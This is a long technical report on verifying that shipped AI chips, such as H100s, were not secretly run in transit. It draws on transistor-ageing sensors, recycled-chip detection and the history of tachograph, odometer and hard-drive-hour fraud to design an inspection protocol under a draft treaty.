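A transistor is a switch that turns on when a voltage reaches its gate, a contact separated from the rest of the device by a very thin insulating layer. While the voltage is on, electric charge collects in this layer and some chemical bonds at its edge break. The transistor then needs a higher voltage to turn on, so at its normal voltage it switches more slowly. Engineers call this bias temperature instability, or BTI. Heat and higher voltages speed it up, and part of it reverses once the voltage is off. In a second process, hot carrier injection, fast-moving electrons lodge near the insulator while the transistor is switching, causing damage that is harder to reverse.

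Wear slows a chip only slightly. In *A Built-In BTI Monitor for Long-Term Data Collection in IBM Microprocessors*, Lu and Jenkins (2012) expected BTI to change a transistor's current by a few percent over five to ten years. In their laboratory test, 50-millivolt ripples in the power supply changed a circuit's speed by 5 percent. A single measurement of a chip's speed therefore reveals little about its wear.

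### Comparing a stressed ring with a rested one

The usual wear sensor is built from ring oscillators. A ring oscillator is a loop with an odd number of gates that each turn a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1. Because the number is odd, the loop never settles, and a signal keeps travelling round it. As the transistors wear, the signal completes fewer laps per second. The sensor has two identical rings side by side, one that runs whenever the chip has power and one that runs only during measurements. Temperature and voltage affect both about equally, so a growing difference between their speeds mostly reflects wear.

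*Silicon odometer* (2007), which its inventors described more fully in 2008, measures the beat frequency, the difference between the two rings' speeds. If the rested ring runs at 1,000 MHz and the stressed one at 990 MHz, the beat is 10 MHz. If the stressed ring then slows by another 0.1 percent, the beat rises to about 11 MHz, a 10 percent increase. On a test chip, this method resolved delays 50 times more finely than earlier techniques.

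IBM later built pairs of rings into the processors of its z196 servers and collected readings from customers' machines for more than 500 days. The rested ring in each pair ran only during a weekly measurement, which would add up to about a quarter of a second in ten years. In 50 consecutive readings, each ring's speed varied by about 0.6 percent, but the ratio of the two speeds varied by only 0.015 percent.

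### Detectors of recycled chips

Other researchers adapted the paired rings to catch used chips that dealers sell as new. A buyer usually has only one reading, so the manufacturer sets a threshold and the buyer treats any chip with a reading above it as used. Two new rings never match exactly, so a low threshold rejects some new chips and a high one misses some used ones.

Shakya, Guin and colleagues (2015) write in *Performance Optimization for On-Chip Sensors to Detect Recycled ICs* that the first such sensor could detect use only after at least a month, and a later one after three days. Alnuayri, Khursheed and colleagues say in *Differential Aging Sensor to Detect Recycled ICs using Sub-threshold Leakage Current* that the three-day figure assumes the chip runs constantly. Shakya and colleagues also mention a sensor that reportedly detects use within seconds, but it takes up a lot of space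 and depends heavily on its first calibration. *Silicon Dating* reports accuracy above 99 percent within a month of moderate use. *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* (2020) describes the two-ring comparison as inaccurate because manufacturing differences disturb it.

Isaka, Shintani and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Unsupervised Recycled Field-Programmable Gate Array Detection*, measured thousands of rings on each of 35 real FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can rewire. Neighbouring rings on a new chip run at similar speeds, so a sudden difference suggests that somebody has used one area more than another. The researchers ran nine of the chips at 135 °C for one to six hours, roughly equivalent to 3 to 18 days of normal use, and let them rest for five days. Their method detected eight of the nine, missing one of the two with three days' equivalent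 use, and raised no false alarms on the 35 new chips. An older method missed all nine when it used every ring. The researchers think the rest period made their test harder than the one the older method had passed.

A test that raises no false alarms in 35 chips could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 8 percent, which would wrongly flag about 80 chips in a shipment of 1,000. In a smaller test, *Unsupervised Recycled FPGA Detection Using Symmetry Analysis* (2023) identified all three aged chips but also flagged one of ten new ones. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) warns that genuine but aged parts can resemble counterfeit or reworked ones, and that good reference measurements may be expensive to obtain.

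None of these tests used an AI chip. An inspector can't add rings to an H100, although Alnuayri and colleagues say modern chips already contain some for monitoring manufacture. The manufacturer would have to let inspectors read them. *Ageing Monitoring for Commercial Microcontrollers Based on Timing Windows* (2026) describes a method that needs no built-in sensor, because it raises the clock frequency until a worn chip starts making errors. Something similar might work on an AI chip if its firmware allowed the necessary clock settings.

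The reading should not pass through firmware that the holder might control. The chip could instead send the ring's signal to an external contact, where the inspector could time it with their own instrument.

### A new chip and an old one

BTI slows a chip quickly at first and then more and more gradually. Engineers usually describe this with a power law:

slowing = B × tⁿ

Here t is the running time, B depends on the chip and its operating conditions, and n is well below 1. The table uses n = 0.2 and assumes constant conditions:

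| Secret running time | New chip: share of the slowing expected after two years | Two-year-old chip: increase in its total slowing |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 hours | 17% | 0.003% |
| 14 days | 45% | 0.4% |
| 90 days | 66% | 2.4% |

The exponent is uncertain, but the contrast between new and old chips doesn't depend on its exact value. Lu and Jenkins give a theoretical value of about 0.16 and fitted 0.174 to one customer's server, but they warn that quite different values could fit almost as well. With 0.16, the 14-day figures become 53 percent for the new chip and 0.3 percent for the old one. Alnuayri and colleagues simulated a ring that slowed by 5 percent after 15 days and 20.9 percent after two years at 25 °C. The 15-day slowdown is therefore 24 percent of the two-year slowdown, about half the table's figure for a new chip, which implies an exponent near 0.37. With that exponent, the old chip's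 increase would be about 0.7 percent. Their model includes hot carrier injection as well as BTI. *NonSense* (2026), a study of tamper sensors on FPGAs, also found that the largest shift came early in 535 hours of ageing.

If two years of use slow a stressed ring by 1 percent, 14 days would slow a new ring by 0.45 percent, which is 30 times the scatter in IBM's readings. The same 14 days would slow a two-year-old ring by only another 0.004 percent, about a quarter of the scatter. Averaging 50 readings could reduce the random error to about 0.002 percent, but small changes in temperature or recovery could still hide the slowing.

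Field data also suggest that the effect on older chips is tiny. *Switching Frequency as FPGA Monitor* (2024) tracked deployed FPGAs for 280 days, and the median ring oscillator slowed by 0.064 percent over that time. That averages 0.003 percent every two weeks, only slightly more than the 0.002 percent mean error in the study's forecasts of the oscillators' speeds.

An inspector has one advantage over someone buying a suspected recycled chip, because the inspector can measure the same chip before it leaves. If the speed differences between new pairs of rings had a standard deviation of 0.2 percent, a buyer looking for 0.45 percent of slowing would misjudge about 13 percent of both new and used chips, even with the threshold halfway between the two groups. An inspector with a departure reading can subtract each pair's starting difference.

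A "new" chip also has to be almost unused. Manufacturers often test chips at high temperature and voltage before selling them, and Lu and Jenkins could not tell how much wear IBM's chips had at the start. If factory testing caused as much wear as ten days of normal use, a later 14-day run would add only about 8 percent of the two-year slowing, not 45 percent. By Isaka and colleagues' conversion, a little over three hours at 135 °C would cause ten days' worth of wear. The sensor Shakya and colleagues studied avoids this problem by keeping both rings switched off during manufacture and testing.

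Drewes, Althoff and colleagues (2023) directly compared new and old hardware in *Pentimento*. They held wires inside FPGAs at fixed values for 200 hours and measured changes in the time signals took to cross them. On the longest routes, the timing shifted by 10 to 11 picoseconds on a new chip but by no more than 2 on rented cloud chips that may have been four years old. The formula with n = 0.2 would predict a difference of about 300 times, much more than they observed, possibly because earlier customers had hardly used those routes. The temperatures also differed, since the new chip was in a 60 °C oven and the cloud chips' temperature was uncontrolled.

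If unused circuits in an old chip stay fairly fresh, a designer could add several spare pairs of rings that stay off in the data centre. The inspector's transit-mode command would connect a new pair for each journey, so a secret run would wear a fresh ring however old the rest of the chip was. IBM's complete monitor measured only 40 by 60 micrometres, so 100 of them would occupy about a quarter of a square millimetre. The stressed ring would have to share its power supply with the arithmetic circuits, or the holder might run the chip with the ring switched off. Existing chips would not benefit. On a new chip, a counter in one-time-programmable memory would measure running time more precisely, so the rings would be useful mainly as a check on that counter.

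### Recovery, cool running and baking

A worn chip regains some of its lost speed when it is not in use. In *A Ring-Oscillator-Based Degradation Monitor Concept with Tamper Detection Capability*, Diaz-Fortuny, Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues wore out rings by running them far above their normal voltage, then left them at room temperature for 36 hours. Rings that had been oscillating regained 11 percent of the speed they had lost, and rings that had been powered but not oscillating regained 19 percent. Shakya and colleagues note that the effects of wear become permanent over a chip's life, so an old chip probably recovers less. But if a chip that had slowed by 1 percent regained even a hundredth of that loss in transit, the speedup would be more than twice the slowdown caused by a secret 14-day run. An old chip that was not run in transit might therefore arrive slightly faster than it left.

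The trace on a new chip lasts longer. Drewes and colleagues found that, after they reversed the values on the wires, some routes recovered in 30 to 50 hours while others took more than 200. In an earlier experiment they describe, researchers ran an FPGA hot for 922 hours, left it without power for several weeks and could still recover the data it had held. If a holder stopped running the chip a few days before arrival, some of the trace would probably fade, but not all.

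Running the chips cool helps the holder only a little. By the conversion Isaka and colleagues use, a chip ages about 4.6 times as fast at 80 °C as at 50 °C. But if slowing grows with time to the power 0.2, 14 days at 50 °C would still cause almost three quarters as much slowing as 14 days at 80 °C. The verifier can detect such a run on a new chip but can't reliably infer its length, because a short hot run and a long cool one may cause the same slowing.

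Strong heat can remove most of the wear. In Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues' tests on bare laboratory chips, 12 hours at 200 °C left about a quarter of the original slowing, and a further 72 hours at 300 °C left between 3 and 10 percent. Ordinary solder would melt at 300 °C, so a holder could hardly bake an assembled AI board at that temperature without damaging it. The researchers propose adding a second set of rings that the factory wears out deliberately. Normal rest would restore these rings only a little. Baking would restore them far more than rest could, which would show that somebody had heated the chip. The researchers tested the rings' behaviour but had not yet built the complete monitor.

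### Memory faults, connectors, paste and dust

Memory also wears, and some parts wear more than others. *PUF for the Commons* (2023) examined small processors from a public test facility, most of which had run for 2,500 to 8,000 hours, and found strong signs of wear in the part of the memory that users' programs normally occupied. Those hours equal three to eleven months of continuous running, so the result gives little indication of whether running a chip during a two-week journey would leave detectable wear.

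A map of faulty memory locations, recorded at departure and again on arrival, might change sooner. The rest of the evidence is on the outside of the hardware, and photographs from departure would make it much easier to judge:

| Sign on arrival | What it could support | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New entries in the memory-fault map | The memory had power after departure | A declared test, or a weak cell that the departure test missed |
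| Fresh scratches on connector contacts | Somebody unplugged the board or plugged it in | A customs check, or reseating a loose board after a rough journey |
| Disturbed thermal paste, which carries heat from the chip to its cooler | Somebody removed the cooler | A repair, or a different cooler for the new site |
| New dust in the fans and cooling fins | Air passed through the server | An open crate, a dirty warehouse or dust that nobody noted at departure |

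Scratches and disturbed thermal paste are evidence that a chip was handled, but not that it was run. A chip plugged in for five minutes may have the same scratches as one that ran for two weeks. A holder who runs the chips in their original servers may leave neither sign.

Dust is more closely related to running time because a running server's fans have to move air. In 14 days, the fans in an eight-chip H100 server would draw in about 600,000 cubic metres. If we assume 50 micrograms of dust per cubic metre, about 30 grams would enter the server, and some of it would stay there. A holder could filter the air or clean the server afterwards. If departure photographs show a dusty server and it arrives spotless, the inspector should ask who opened it, though a careful owner may have cleaned it before installing it at the new site.

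## How tachographs, odometers and hard-drive meters were falsified

AI chip holders have not yet had a treaty they could evade by falsifying a chip's usage record, so nobody knows from experience how well such a record would resist tampering. Owners of other metered devices have had reasons to cheat for decades. Haulage firms, car sellers and dealers in used hard drives all possess a device that records its own use, and all can make money if the record shows less use than took place.

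### The digital tachograph

A tachograph is a recorder in the cab of a truck or bus. European law limits how long people may drive before they rest, and inspectors use the tachograph to check that drivers comply. Digital tachographs have been in service since May 2006, according to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016).

A motion sensor connected to the gearbox sends pulses to the recorder, which converts them into speed and distance. Once a workshop has paired the two, they exchange cryptographically protected messages, so a device spliced into the cable can't easily imitate the sensor. The recorder stores its 20 most recent pairings and the sensor stores its first and latest, so swapping the sensor leaves a record in both.

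*Regulation (EU) No 165/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), the basic law on tachographs, provides for four kinds of smart card. The driver card identifies the driver and stores a record of the driver's activities. The company card lets a haulage firm read its own data, and the control card gives police and inspectors access. The workshop card is the most powerful because its holder can calibrate the recorder, which includes changing its clock and distance reading.

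An approved workshop also seals the parts, including the connection between sensor and gearbox, and puts its own mark on the seals. Anyone who breaks a seal to repair the vehicle must write down when and why, and a workshop must replace the seal within seven days. Workshops inspect every tachograph at least once every two years.

The data that a firm or an inspector downloads has a digital signature. The signature can reveal whether the data was changed after it was signed, but not whether it was right in the first place. The same is true of a chip's signed count.

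The recorder also logs signs of trouble. The law divides these into events, which may come from attempted fraud, and faults, which may come from broken equipment. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799 Annex IC* (2016), the technical rules for the first "smart" version, specifies what the recorder must keep:

| What the recorder logs | What it keeps |
|---|---|
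| Power cuts to the sensor or recorder longer than 0.2 seconds | The longest on each of the last ten days with a cut, and the five longest in a year |
| Interrupted or corrupted data from the sensor | The same |
| Driving without a valid card | The same |
| Other attempts to breach security | The ten most recent of each type |
| Calibrations | The first and the 20 most recent, with the workshop's name and card number |

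The recorder's clock and memory survive up to a year without outside power, and the recorder may log a power cut after the power returns. It keeps a list of the longest power cuts, so even a hundred short ones can't push out a long one, but ten new security breaches of one type can push out an older breach of that type. A chip that stores its start log in a small memory would also have to discard some entries, and should keep the longest sessions as well as the latest.

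### Time away from the wheel

A tachograph record has to cover rest as well as driving, but the tachograph can't measure what drivers do away from the vehicle. When a driver inserts a card, the recorder displays when the driver last took it out and prompts the driver to account for the time since. The driver can declare work, availability or rest, or leave part of the time undeclared. The card stores these declarations, while the vehicle's own memory stores only a flag showing that the driver made some, which at least keeps declarations separate from measurements. If a driver declares nine hours of rest but spent them unloading pallets, the tachograph has no data that contradicts the declaration.

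Driving is harder to hide, because the recorder saves the distance reading each time a driver inserts or removes a card, and at midnight. If the reading is 412,300 km when a driver removes the card on Friday and 412,650 km when the next card goes in on Monday, somebody drove 350 km in between. The recorder should also have logged that the vehicle was driven without a card.

As with a chip's departure and arrival readings, the comparison works only on the condition that every use raises the count.

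### Magnets, remote controls and workshops

The best-known manipulation defeats that condition without breaking any cryptography. In 2008, de Jong reported in the trade magazine *Commercial Motor* on a Dutch television programme about drivers who used a magnet to disturb the motion sensor. The tachograph stopped recording distance while the truck kept moving. The messages on the cable could still be genuine, because the magnet interfered before the sensor made its measurement. Whether the trick worked apparently depended on the strength of the magnet and the make of truck.

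The case became public because a driver faced dismissal for refusing to use a magnet, and his union said the practice was widespread. The driver may therefore not be the person who wants the false record, and the same could be true of a technician in a warehouse that stores AI chips.

An impact assessment by the European Commission (2011) listed four weaknesses in the tachograph system: seals that did not reliably reveal tampering, vulnerable encryption, misused driver cards, and fraudulent or negligent workshops. Only the second is mainly a cryptographic problem. A driver who uses a colleague's card creates a genuine record for the wrong person, and a dishonest workshop can use its own card to make a change that looks authorised.

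Tampering methods have kept changing. Trans.info reports that in a French case in 2026, a driver could influence the tachograph system from inside the cab with a remote control instead of a magnet. French law allows up to a year in prison and a €30,000 fine for falsifying the data, and Sweden has introduced prison terms for tampering. Spain also treats manipulation as a crime, but trans.info notes that an employer is liable only if it took part in the manipulation or knowingly tolerated it.

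### How common tachograph fraud is

Police checks and specialist inspections give very different figures for how common tachograph manipulation is. During one week in February 2021, police forces in the European network ROADPOL checked 240,924 trucks and 88,505 buses and found 796 manipulated digital tachographs, or about one per 400 vehicles, according to ROADPOL's *Manipulating Tachographs On the Rise* (2021). An operation in October 2020 had found 321 among 206,304 trucks, or about one in 640. ROADPOL took this as a sign that manipulation was growing, but two operations are weak evidence of a trend, and officers may have looked harder the second time.

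Dutch transport inspectors find manipulation in 5 to 30 percent of inspections, according to trans.info's *Authorities in Netherlands calculate annual losses caused by tachograph manipulation*. Part of the gap probably arises because specialist inspectors choose suspicious vehicles and examine them more thoroughly. Neither figure gives the true rate for all trucks.

The changes within the Dutch range are more informative. Inspector Bert van Voorthuizen compares the work to hide and seek. When inspectors work out the latest method, they find manipulation in about 30 percent of checks. When the figure later drops, they conclude that somebody has invented a new method.

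If drivers were cheating in about 30 percent of the inspected trucks throughout, inspectors missed five out of six cheats in the worst periods, when they found cheating in only 5 percent of trucks. With that miss rate, a clean reading from a chip would lower a verifier's estimate of the chance of secret running only from 10 percent to about 8 percent. A run of clean readings is therefore poor evidence that a meter works, unless somebody regularly tests the meter with the newest known attacks.

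### The two smart versions

The first smart tachograph, required in new vehicles from June 2019, compares the motion sensor's readings with satellite positioning. If the sensor registers no movement while the truck's satellite position is changing, the recorder logs a "vehicle motion conflict". A magnet near the sensor doesn't change the satellite signal, so a cheat now has to defeat two independent measurements.

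SOE's *Do you feel lucky*, an article from a British engineers' society, explains that newer tachographs also receive a motion signal from the anti-lock brakes or a similar system. An investigator can also compare the tachograph's data with faults stored elsewhere in the vehicle, so someone who falsifies only the tachograph may leave a contradictory record in the braking system.

The rules deliberately leave gaps in the satellite check to avoid false alarms, and dishonest drivers can imitate the situations they exempt. The recorder logs no motion conflict when it has no satellite position, since honest drivers also lose the signal in tunnels and areas of poor reception. It logs missing satellite data as a separate event only after more than three hours of driving. It also suspends the conflict check when the driver declares a ferry or train crossing, because the truck is then moving while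 its wheels are still.

The second version of the smart tachograph closes some of these gaps. It records the truck's position at every border crossing and whenever the driver loads or unloads, as well as at the start and end of the working day and every three hours of driving. Even old trucks must now have it if they work outside their home country, so hauliers can't keep using older, weaker recorders there.

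It also looks for physically implausible movement. Stoneridge's *Service Information Letter 24_012*, a notice from a tachograph maker to workshops, explains that the recorder now logs an error if the sensor signal implies abnormal acceleration. If a truck's recorded speed falls from 80 km/h to zero within one second, the truck would have had to brake at more than twice the acceleration of gravity, so it is more likely that something interrupted the sensor.

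Officers at the roadside can read some of this by radio as a truck passes. The European Commission's *Remote Communication Function* (2016) describes the radio link, which was introduced with the first smart tachograph. The data cover the latest security breach, the longest power cut, sensor errors, motion conflicts and the dates of the last two calibrations. The second version adds whether the driver has exceeded the permitted driving time. The European Parliament and Council allow officers to use the data only to decide which trucks to stop. The data can't lead to an automatic fine, and officers must delete them within three hours unless the data suggest manipulation.

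The radio check works only where officers have readers. Several countries were late in getting them, according to trans.info's *EU-wide remote tachograph implementation delayed in some countries*.

### Odometers and the price of a used car

Buyers pay more for a car with fewer kilometres on its odometer, so some sellers turn the reading back. newmobility.news' *Europe agrees to adopt Belgian Car-Pass system to combat odometer fraud* (2025) reports an estimated €5.6 to €9.6 billion a year in damage in the European Union, and says the problem is worst when cars cross borders.

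Rates for individual countries come largely from carVertical, a company that sells vehicle histories and benefits when buyers worry about fraud. According to The Brussels Times' *Belgium keeps 8th spot in Europe's used car market transparency index*, carVertical found rolled-back mileage in 10.8 percent of cars in Latvia, 7.5 percent in Romania, 7 percent in Lithuania and 5.9 percent in Estonia. The figures cover reports that its customers bought between September 2024 and August 2025. Customers choose which cars to check and may choose suspicious ones, which would make the rates too high for used cars in general. The count would also miss any rollback with no earlier reading on file, which would make the rates too low. carVertical's *Cost of odometer fraud in Europe* uses the same kind of data for an estimate covering 17 countries.

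Digital odometers are still rolled back. The ten largest rollbacks that Belgium's mileage register found in 2025 include a 2018 Volkswagen and a 2019 Mercedes, each with more than 310,000 km removed. A digital odometer stores the mileage as a number in memory, so anyone who can write to that memory can change the mileage without mechanical tampering.

Making an odometer reading permanent would cause trouble for honest owners, because a repairer who replaces a failed instrument panel has to enter the old mileage into the new one. The tachograph rules allow repairers to change a distance reading when necessary, but require the recorder to store the old value, the new value and the workshop's card number. A car buyer needs a similar record of changes, preferably one that the seller can't edit.

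### Belgium's register of outside readings

Belgium has kept such a history since late 2006. Garages, tyre companies, body shops and inspection stations must report a vehicle's odometer reading whenever they work on it, and manufacturers must report readings from internet-connected cars. Anyone who sells a used car must give the buyer a Car-Pass, a document that lists the readings. If the seller doesn't, the buyer can cancel the sale and get a full refund.

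Car-Pass' *Annual Report* says that new cases of odometer tampering fell from more than 60,000 a year to 1,466 in 2025. Tampering affected 0.12 percent of domestic sales and 0.5 percent of imports. The average rollback was 79,379 km.

The before and after figures in that comparison come from different methods. The first is an estimate, reported by Car-Pass, that sellers had rolled back the odometers of at least 10 percent of used cars in the years before the register. The second counts only rollbacks that can be detected from the register, when a car's reading at sale is lower than an earlier one. Car-Pass could get useful earlier readings for only a little more than half of imported vehicles. If fraud was equally common among the rest, the true number of import cases could be almost twice the 543 it found.

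Even so, a fall of about 97 percent is too large to dismiss as a change in counting, and cars imported from the Netherlands provide a separate test. Belgium began exchanging readings with the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, which exposed many rollbacks in these cars. Chini's *More fraud with secondhand cars in Belgium* reports that fraud in them fell by 58 percent within two years. Car-Pass' *Exchange of odometer readings between EU member states urgently needed* later put the fall at 90 percent. The decline followed the arrival of the Dutch data, which is good evidence that outside readings deter fraud as well as record it.

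The register has not eliminated odometer fraud. *Speedometer fraud almost entirely vanishes in Belgium* (The Brussels Times) reports 1,239 detected cases in 2014 and 1,197 in 2015, and *Car-Pass posts another record year* (The Brussels Times, 2025) reports 1,640 in 2023 and 1,411 in 2024. Some sellers evidently still try, perhaps because they don't know about the earlier readings or expect the buyer not to check them.

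The register also depends on the people who supply its readings. The Brussels Times' *Clamping down on odometer fraud* reports that a significant number of manufacturers failed to send the required readings, despite reminders and warnings.

A seller can still hide the distance driven since the last outside reading. The average used car in the 2025 figures was 9.8 years old and had covered 107,127 km, or about 11,000 km a year. Cars with any readings that year averaged about 3.2. A typical seller could therefore hide roughly 3,400 km, which would hardly change the price.

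### The European proposal

In April 2025 the European Commission proposed a system close to Belgium's for the whole EU. Repairers would have to record a vehicle's mileage whenever they worked on it, manufacturers would report readings from connected cars every three months, and countries would share the data. The Council of the EU's *Four-column document* (2026) dates the governments' position to December 4, 2025 and Parliament's decision to negotiate to May 21, 2026. Like the Commission, Parliament wanted to require repair garages to record readings, according to the European Parliament's *Periodic vehicle checks* (2026).

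The Council of the EU's *Roadworthiness package* (2026) confirms that negotiators reached a provisional agreement on December 2, 2026. It is weaker on repairers. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter controls on odometer fraud and modern car systems inspections* (2026) reports that countries must store readings from periodic inspections in national databases, but need only find other ways to collect mileage, such as allowing repairers to contribute. Buyers will have a right to see the history. The agreement keeps regular reporting by manufacturers, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟拟出台新规整治调表二手车，车辆里程数据将实现全链条可查* (2026), a Chinese summary of a German news report.

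EU minimum rules require a car more than four years old to be inspected only every two years. If no one else records the odometer between inspections, the seller of a car driven 11,000 km a year could hide up to 22,000 km, more than six times as much as in Belgium. Parliament and the Council still have to adopt the text formally, and countries will then have three years to put it into national law.

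### Used hard drives sold as new

At the end of January 2025, the German technology site heise reported that shops were selling used Seagate hard drives as new. Hard drives record their operating hours in their SMART values, a standard set of figures about a drive's health. Somebody had reset these values, so a drive that had run for thousands of hours in a server showed zero hours.

The fraud came to light because Seagate's server drives also keep operating hours in a second log, called FARM. The heise article *Hard disk fraud* describes drives that reported no running time to the standard SMART query but long use in FARM. Seagate confirmed that people can reset SMART values and said the FARM hours were probably right, according to heise's *Used Seagate hard disks in circulation as new goods*. An unused drive should show zero hours in both, according to *Hard disk fraud*, so buyers knew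 what reading to expect.

Heise's *Fraud with Seagate hard disks* notes that the free program smartmontools could not read the second log before version 7.4. A buyer who ran the usual check would have seen nothing wrong.

Almost 200 heise readers reported affected drives. The reports show that the fraud went beyond one bad batch, but not how common it was, because nobody knows how many readers checked a drive and found it clean. Official Seagate dealers had sold some of the drives, so buying from a trusted seller evidently did not guarantee that a drive had reached the shop by a trustworthy route. heise's *Hard disk fraud* found growing signs that the drives came from China. Hofer's *How to check the operating time of your Seagate HDD* (2025) reports that Seagate denied any blame.

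Fraudsters later falsified the second log too. The fraud spread from server drives to the IronWolf series for network storage, where most reports still involved the simpler method of clearing only the SMART values, according to heise's *Ironwolf also affected*. Then heise's *Even more sophisticated* reported drives with falsified FARM hours, at first 20-terabyte models. By then, the fraudsters had already begun to alter serial numbers.

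The second log therefore worked mainly because the first fraudsters had ignored it or couldn't yet change it. Once buyers began to rely on it, falsifying it became worth the effort. The same could happen to NVIDIA's running-time counter. Few people have had a reason to alter it so far, but an agreement that relied on it would give them a reason.

### What carries over to chips

Binding a sensor to a recorder protects the messages between them, but a magnet can still interfere with what the sensor measures. The truck drives normally even when its sensor is blinded. A chip that stops computing when its counter fails would not have this weakness.

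A tachograph logs power cuts because a truck's recorder should always have power, so any cut is suspicious. A chip in a crate should have no power, so its log should instead record any start as suspicious. A battery-powered monitor on a sealed crate should still log power cuts, because even a short gap might give someone time to open the crate.

Storing readings where the holder can't alter them is the safeguard with the best evidence, but it would protect a shipment less well than it protected Belgian car buyers. To profit, a dishonest car seller has to remove years of driving, which puts the odometer below readings that other people have already recorded. A chip's holder only has to return the count to its departure value, which no earlier reading would contradict. Scheduled readings during storage would help little, since the holder could restore the count before each one. An unannounced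 reading might catch the chip while the count is still too high.

The hard drives and the smart tachograph both had a second record, with very different results. The drive's two logs were in the same device, and people who learned to change one eventually learned to change the other. The truck's satellite check uses a signal from outside the vehicle. For chips, two NVIDIA totals stored in the same flash memory are like the drive's logs. A warehouse electricity meter owned by the power company is closer to the satellite check, though it can't detect small amounts of computing.

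Repairs deserve as much attention as the meter, because a technician may have an honest reason to replace an accelerator's board or reload its firmware in a way that also changes or removes the count. The parties could copy the tachograph rule and record the technician's identity, the count before and after the repair, and the numbers of any broken and new seals. If the old count is unreadable, they should treat the repaired chip as having no evidence for that journey.

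### Where the comparison fails

Tachographs and odometers belong to many owners, most of whom don't cheat or don't cheat together. A shipment of chips has one holder, who can decide to run none of them or all of them, so a low rate of fraud among vehicles doesn't show that few chips would be run secretly. At the rate ROADPOL found among vehicles, one in 400, two or three chips in a shipment of 1,000 H100s would run secretly. They would perform about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in 14 days, which is below the draft treaty's monitoring level, but a holder who chose to cheat could run all 1,000.

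The gains also differ in size and timing. At Belgian driving rates, the average odometer rollback removed about seven years of use, and the reset hard drives had run for thousands of hours. Occasional outside checks can expose fraud on that scale, but a thousand H100s need less than three hours to reach the monitoring level.

None of the reported cases required a laboratory that could open a chip and edit its circuits. The cases are weak evidence about whether such attacks would work, because people who can succeed with a magnet or a reset command have no reason to try anything harder. A state might have a reason to try editing a chip's circuits, and a laboratory that could do it.

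The largest difference is who runs the checks. Under the tachograph law, each member state approves the workshops, issues all four kinds of card and employs the inspectors. This works because the state wants to catch hauliers who cheat. If a state holds the AI chips being shipped, the same arrangement would let the suspected party choose the repairers, issue the cards and employ the inspectors. An agreement could copy the tachograph's technical rules almost unchanged, but it would have to give the other side a part in approving repairs, issuing keys and taking the readings.

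## Checking a shipment and judging odd readings

Suppose an operator moves 1,000 H100s, in 125 eight-chip servers, between two declared sites, with 14 days between the departure and arrival readings. The parties have agreed that at most 10²² FLOP, the draft treaty's monitoring level, may go undetected across the whole shipment. Assume at first that the chips have new firmware that keeps a signed usage count in spare fuses. Each chip writes one mark every time it starts, which covers the first 42 minutes of running, and another for each further 42 minutes.

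### Before the truck leaves

The parties can use the draft treaty's 14-day notice period to write down how they will judge the readings, before either side knows which rule would favour it.

The inspector then compares each chip's serial number and public key with the register, which the draft requires each party to update at least every 90 days. The firmware update comes next, along with the step that stops the chip from accepting older versions. The update has to come before the reading because it restarts the chip, which adds a mark, and because it changes the firmware hash that the inspector will check on arrival. After taking the signed readings, the inspector cancels any unused licences and watches somebody unplug the servers.

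A chip that can't sign a reading at this stage should not be shipped, because nobody could later tell whether the fault began before or during transit.

### Reading the chips on arrival

The inspector should read every chip before anyone runs anything else on it, because operators routinely test hardware when it arrives. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) describes a large fleet whose operator tests chips after assembling them into systems and again after installing the systems. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a company where every server that joins a cluster or returns from repair must pass a stress test of 2 to 2.5 hours.

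A 2.5-hour test on 1,000 H100s could use 9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Each chip would write four marks for the test, and the inspector would have to count the marks as slightly more compute than the shipment's whole allowance. Taking the reading before the test keeps the test out of the transfer interval.

A customs test falls inside the interval, so the holder has to declare it, with the time, the place and the chips' serial numbers. The declaration should reach the inspector before the arrival reading, because an explanation given after the holder has seen the count is much less credible.

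In the table, each chip's count was 12 at departure, and the inspector's own check on arrival adds one mark.

| Outcome | Count on arrival | Most the chip could have done | What the inspector does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 13 | Nothing recorded | Releases the chip |
| Explained start | 14, with one customs test declared | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | Checks the customs record and releases the chip |
| Unexplained start | 33, with no start declared | 5.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Holds the chip and investigates |
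| Unreadable | None | 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP | Tries again, then counts the chip as running for all 14 days |

The last row also covers missing chips, chips with the wrong key or unapproved firmware, and chips from a server with a broken seal. The inspector then adds up the shipment:

possible hidden work = 1.2 × 10²¹ × U + 2.5 × 10¹⁸ × M

U is the number of chips the inspector couldn't clear. M is the total number of new marks on the other chips, not counting the inspector's own marks.

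In a hypothetical shipment of 1,000 chips, 796 are clean, 200 have one mark each from a customs test, one has 20 unexplained marks, and three don't respond. The total is about 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than half the limit. The chip with 20 marks contributes about 1 percent of that, but it needs investigating because the holder left it out of their account. Its marks could come from one session of up to 14 hours or from 20 short starts, and somebody trying to get past the firmware check would cause many short starts.

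### Chips that nobody can clear

Under this rule, eight unreadable chips stay just under the limit, at 9.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, and a ninth takes the shipment over it. The interval for each chip lasts until the inspector reads the chip or gives up, so if the inspector needed two extra days, only seven unreadable chips would fit within the limit.

The rule is hard on an honest holder whose chips break, but it has precedents. The draft treaty likewise counts broken chips as working, and nuclear inspectors also plan for the worst case. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, a study of how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) samples items, models an operator who takes all the nuclear material from as few items as possible.

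A holder might still exploit the eight free places by running eight chips for two weeks and then breaking them. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the holder would destroy about $250,000 of hardware to hide computing that could be rented for about $5,400 at $2 per chip-hour. That is a poor trade unless the holder can secretly put the chips back into service. An unreadable chip should therefore stay out of service until inspectors have examined it.

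### How often honest chips fail

Published failure rates come mostly from chips running in data centres, so they are only an approximate guide for chips in crates, which instead face cold, vibration and rough handling.

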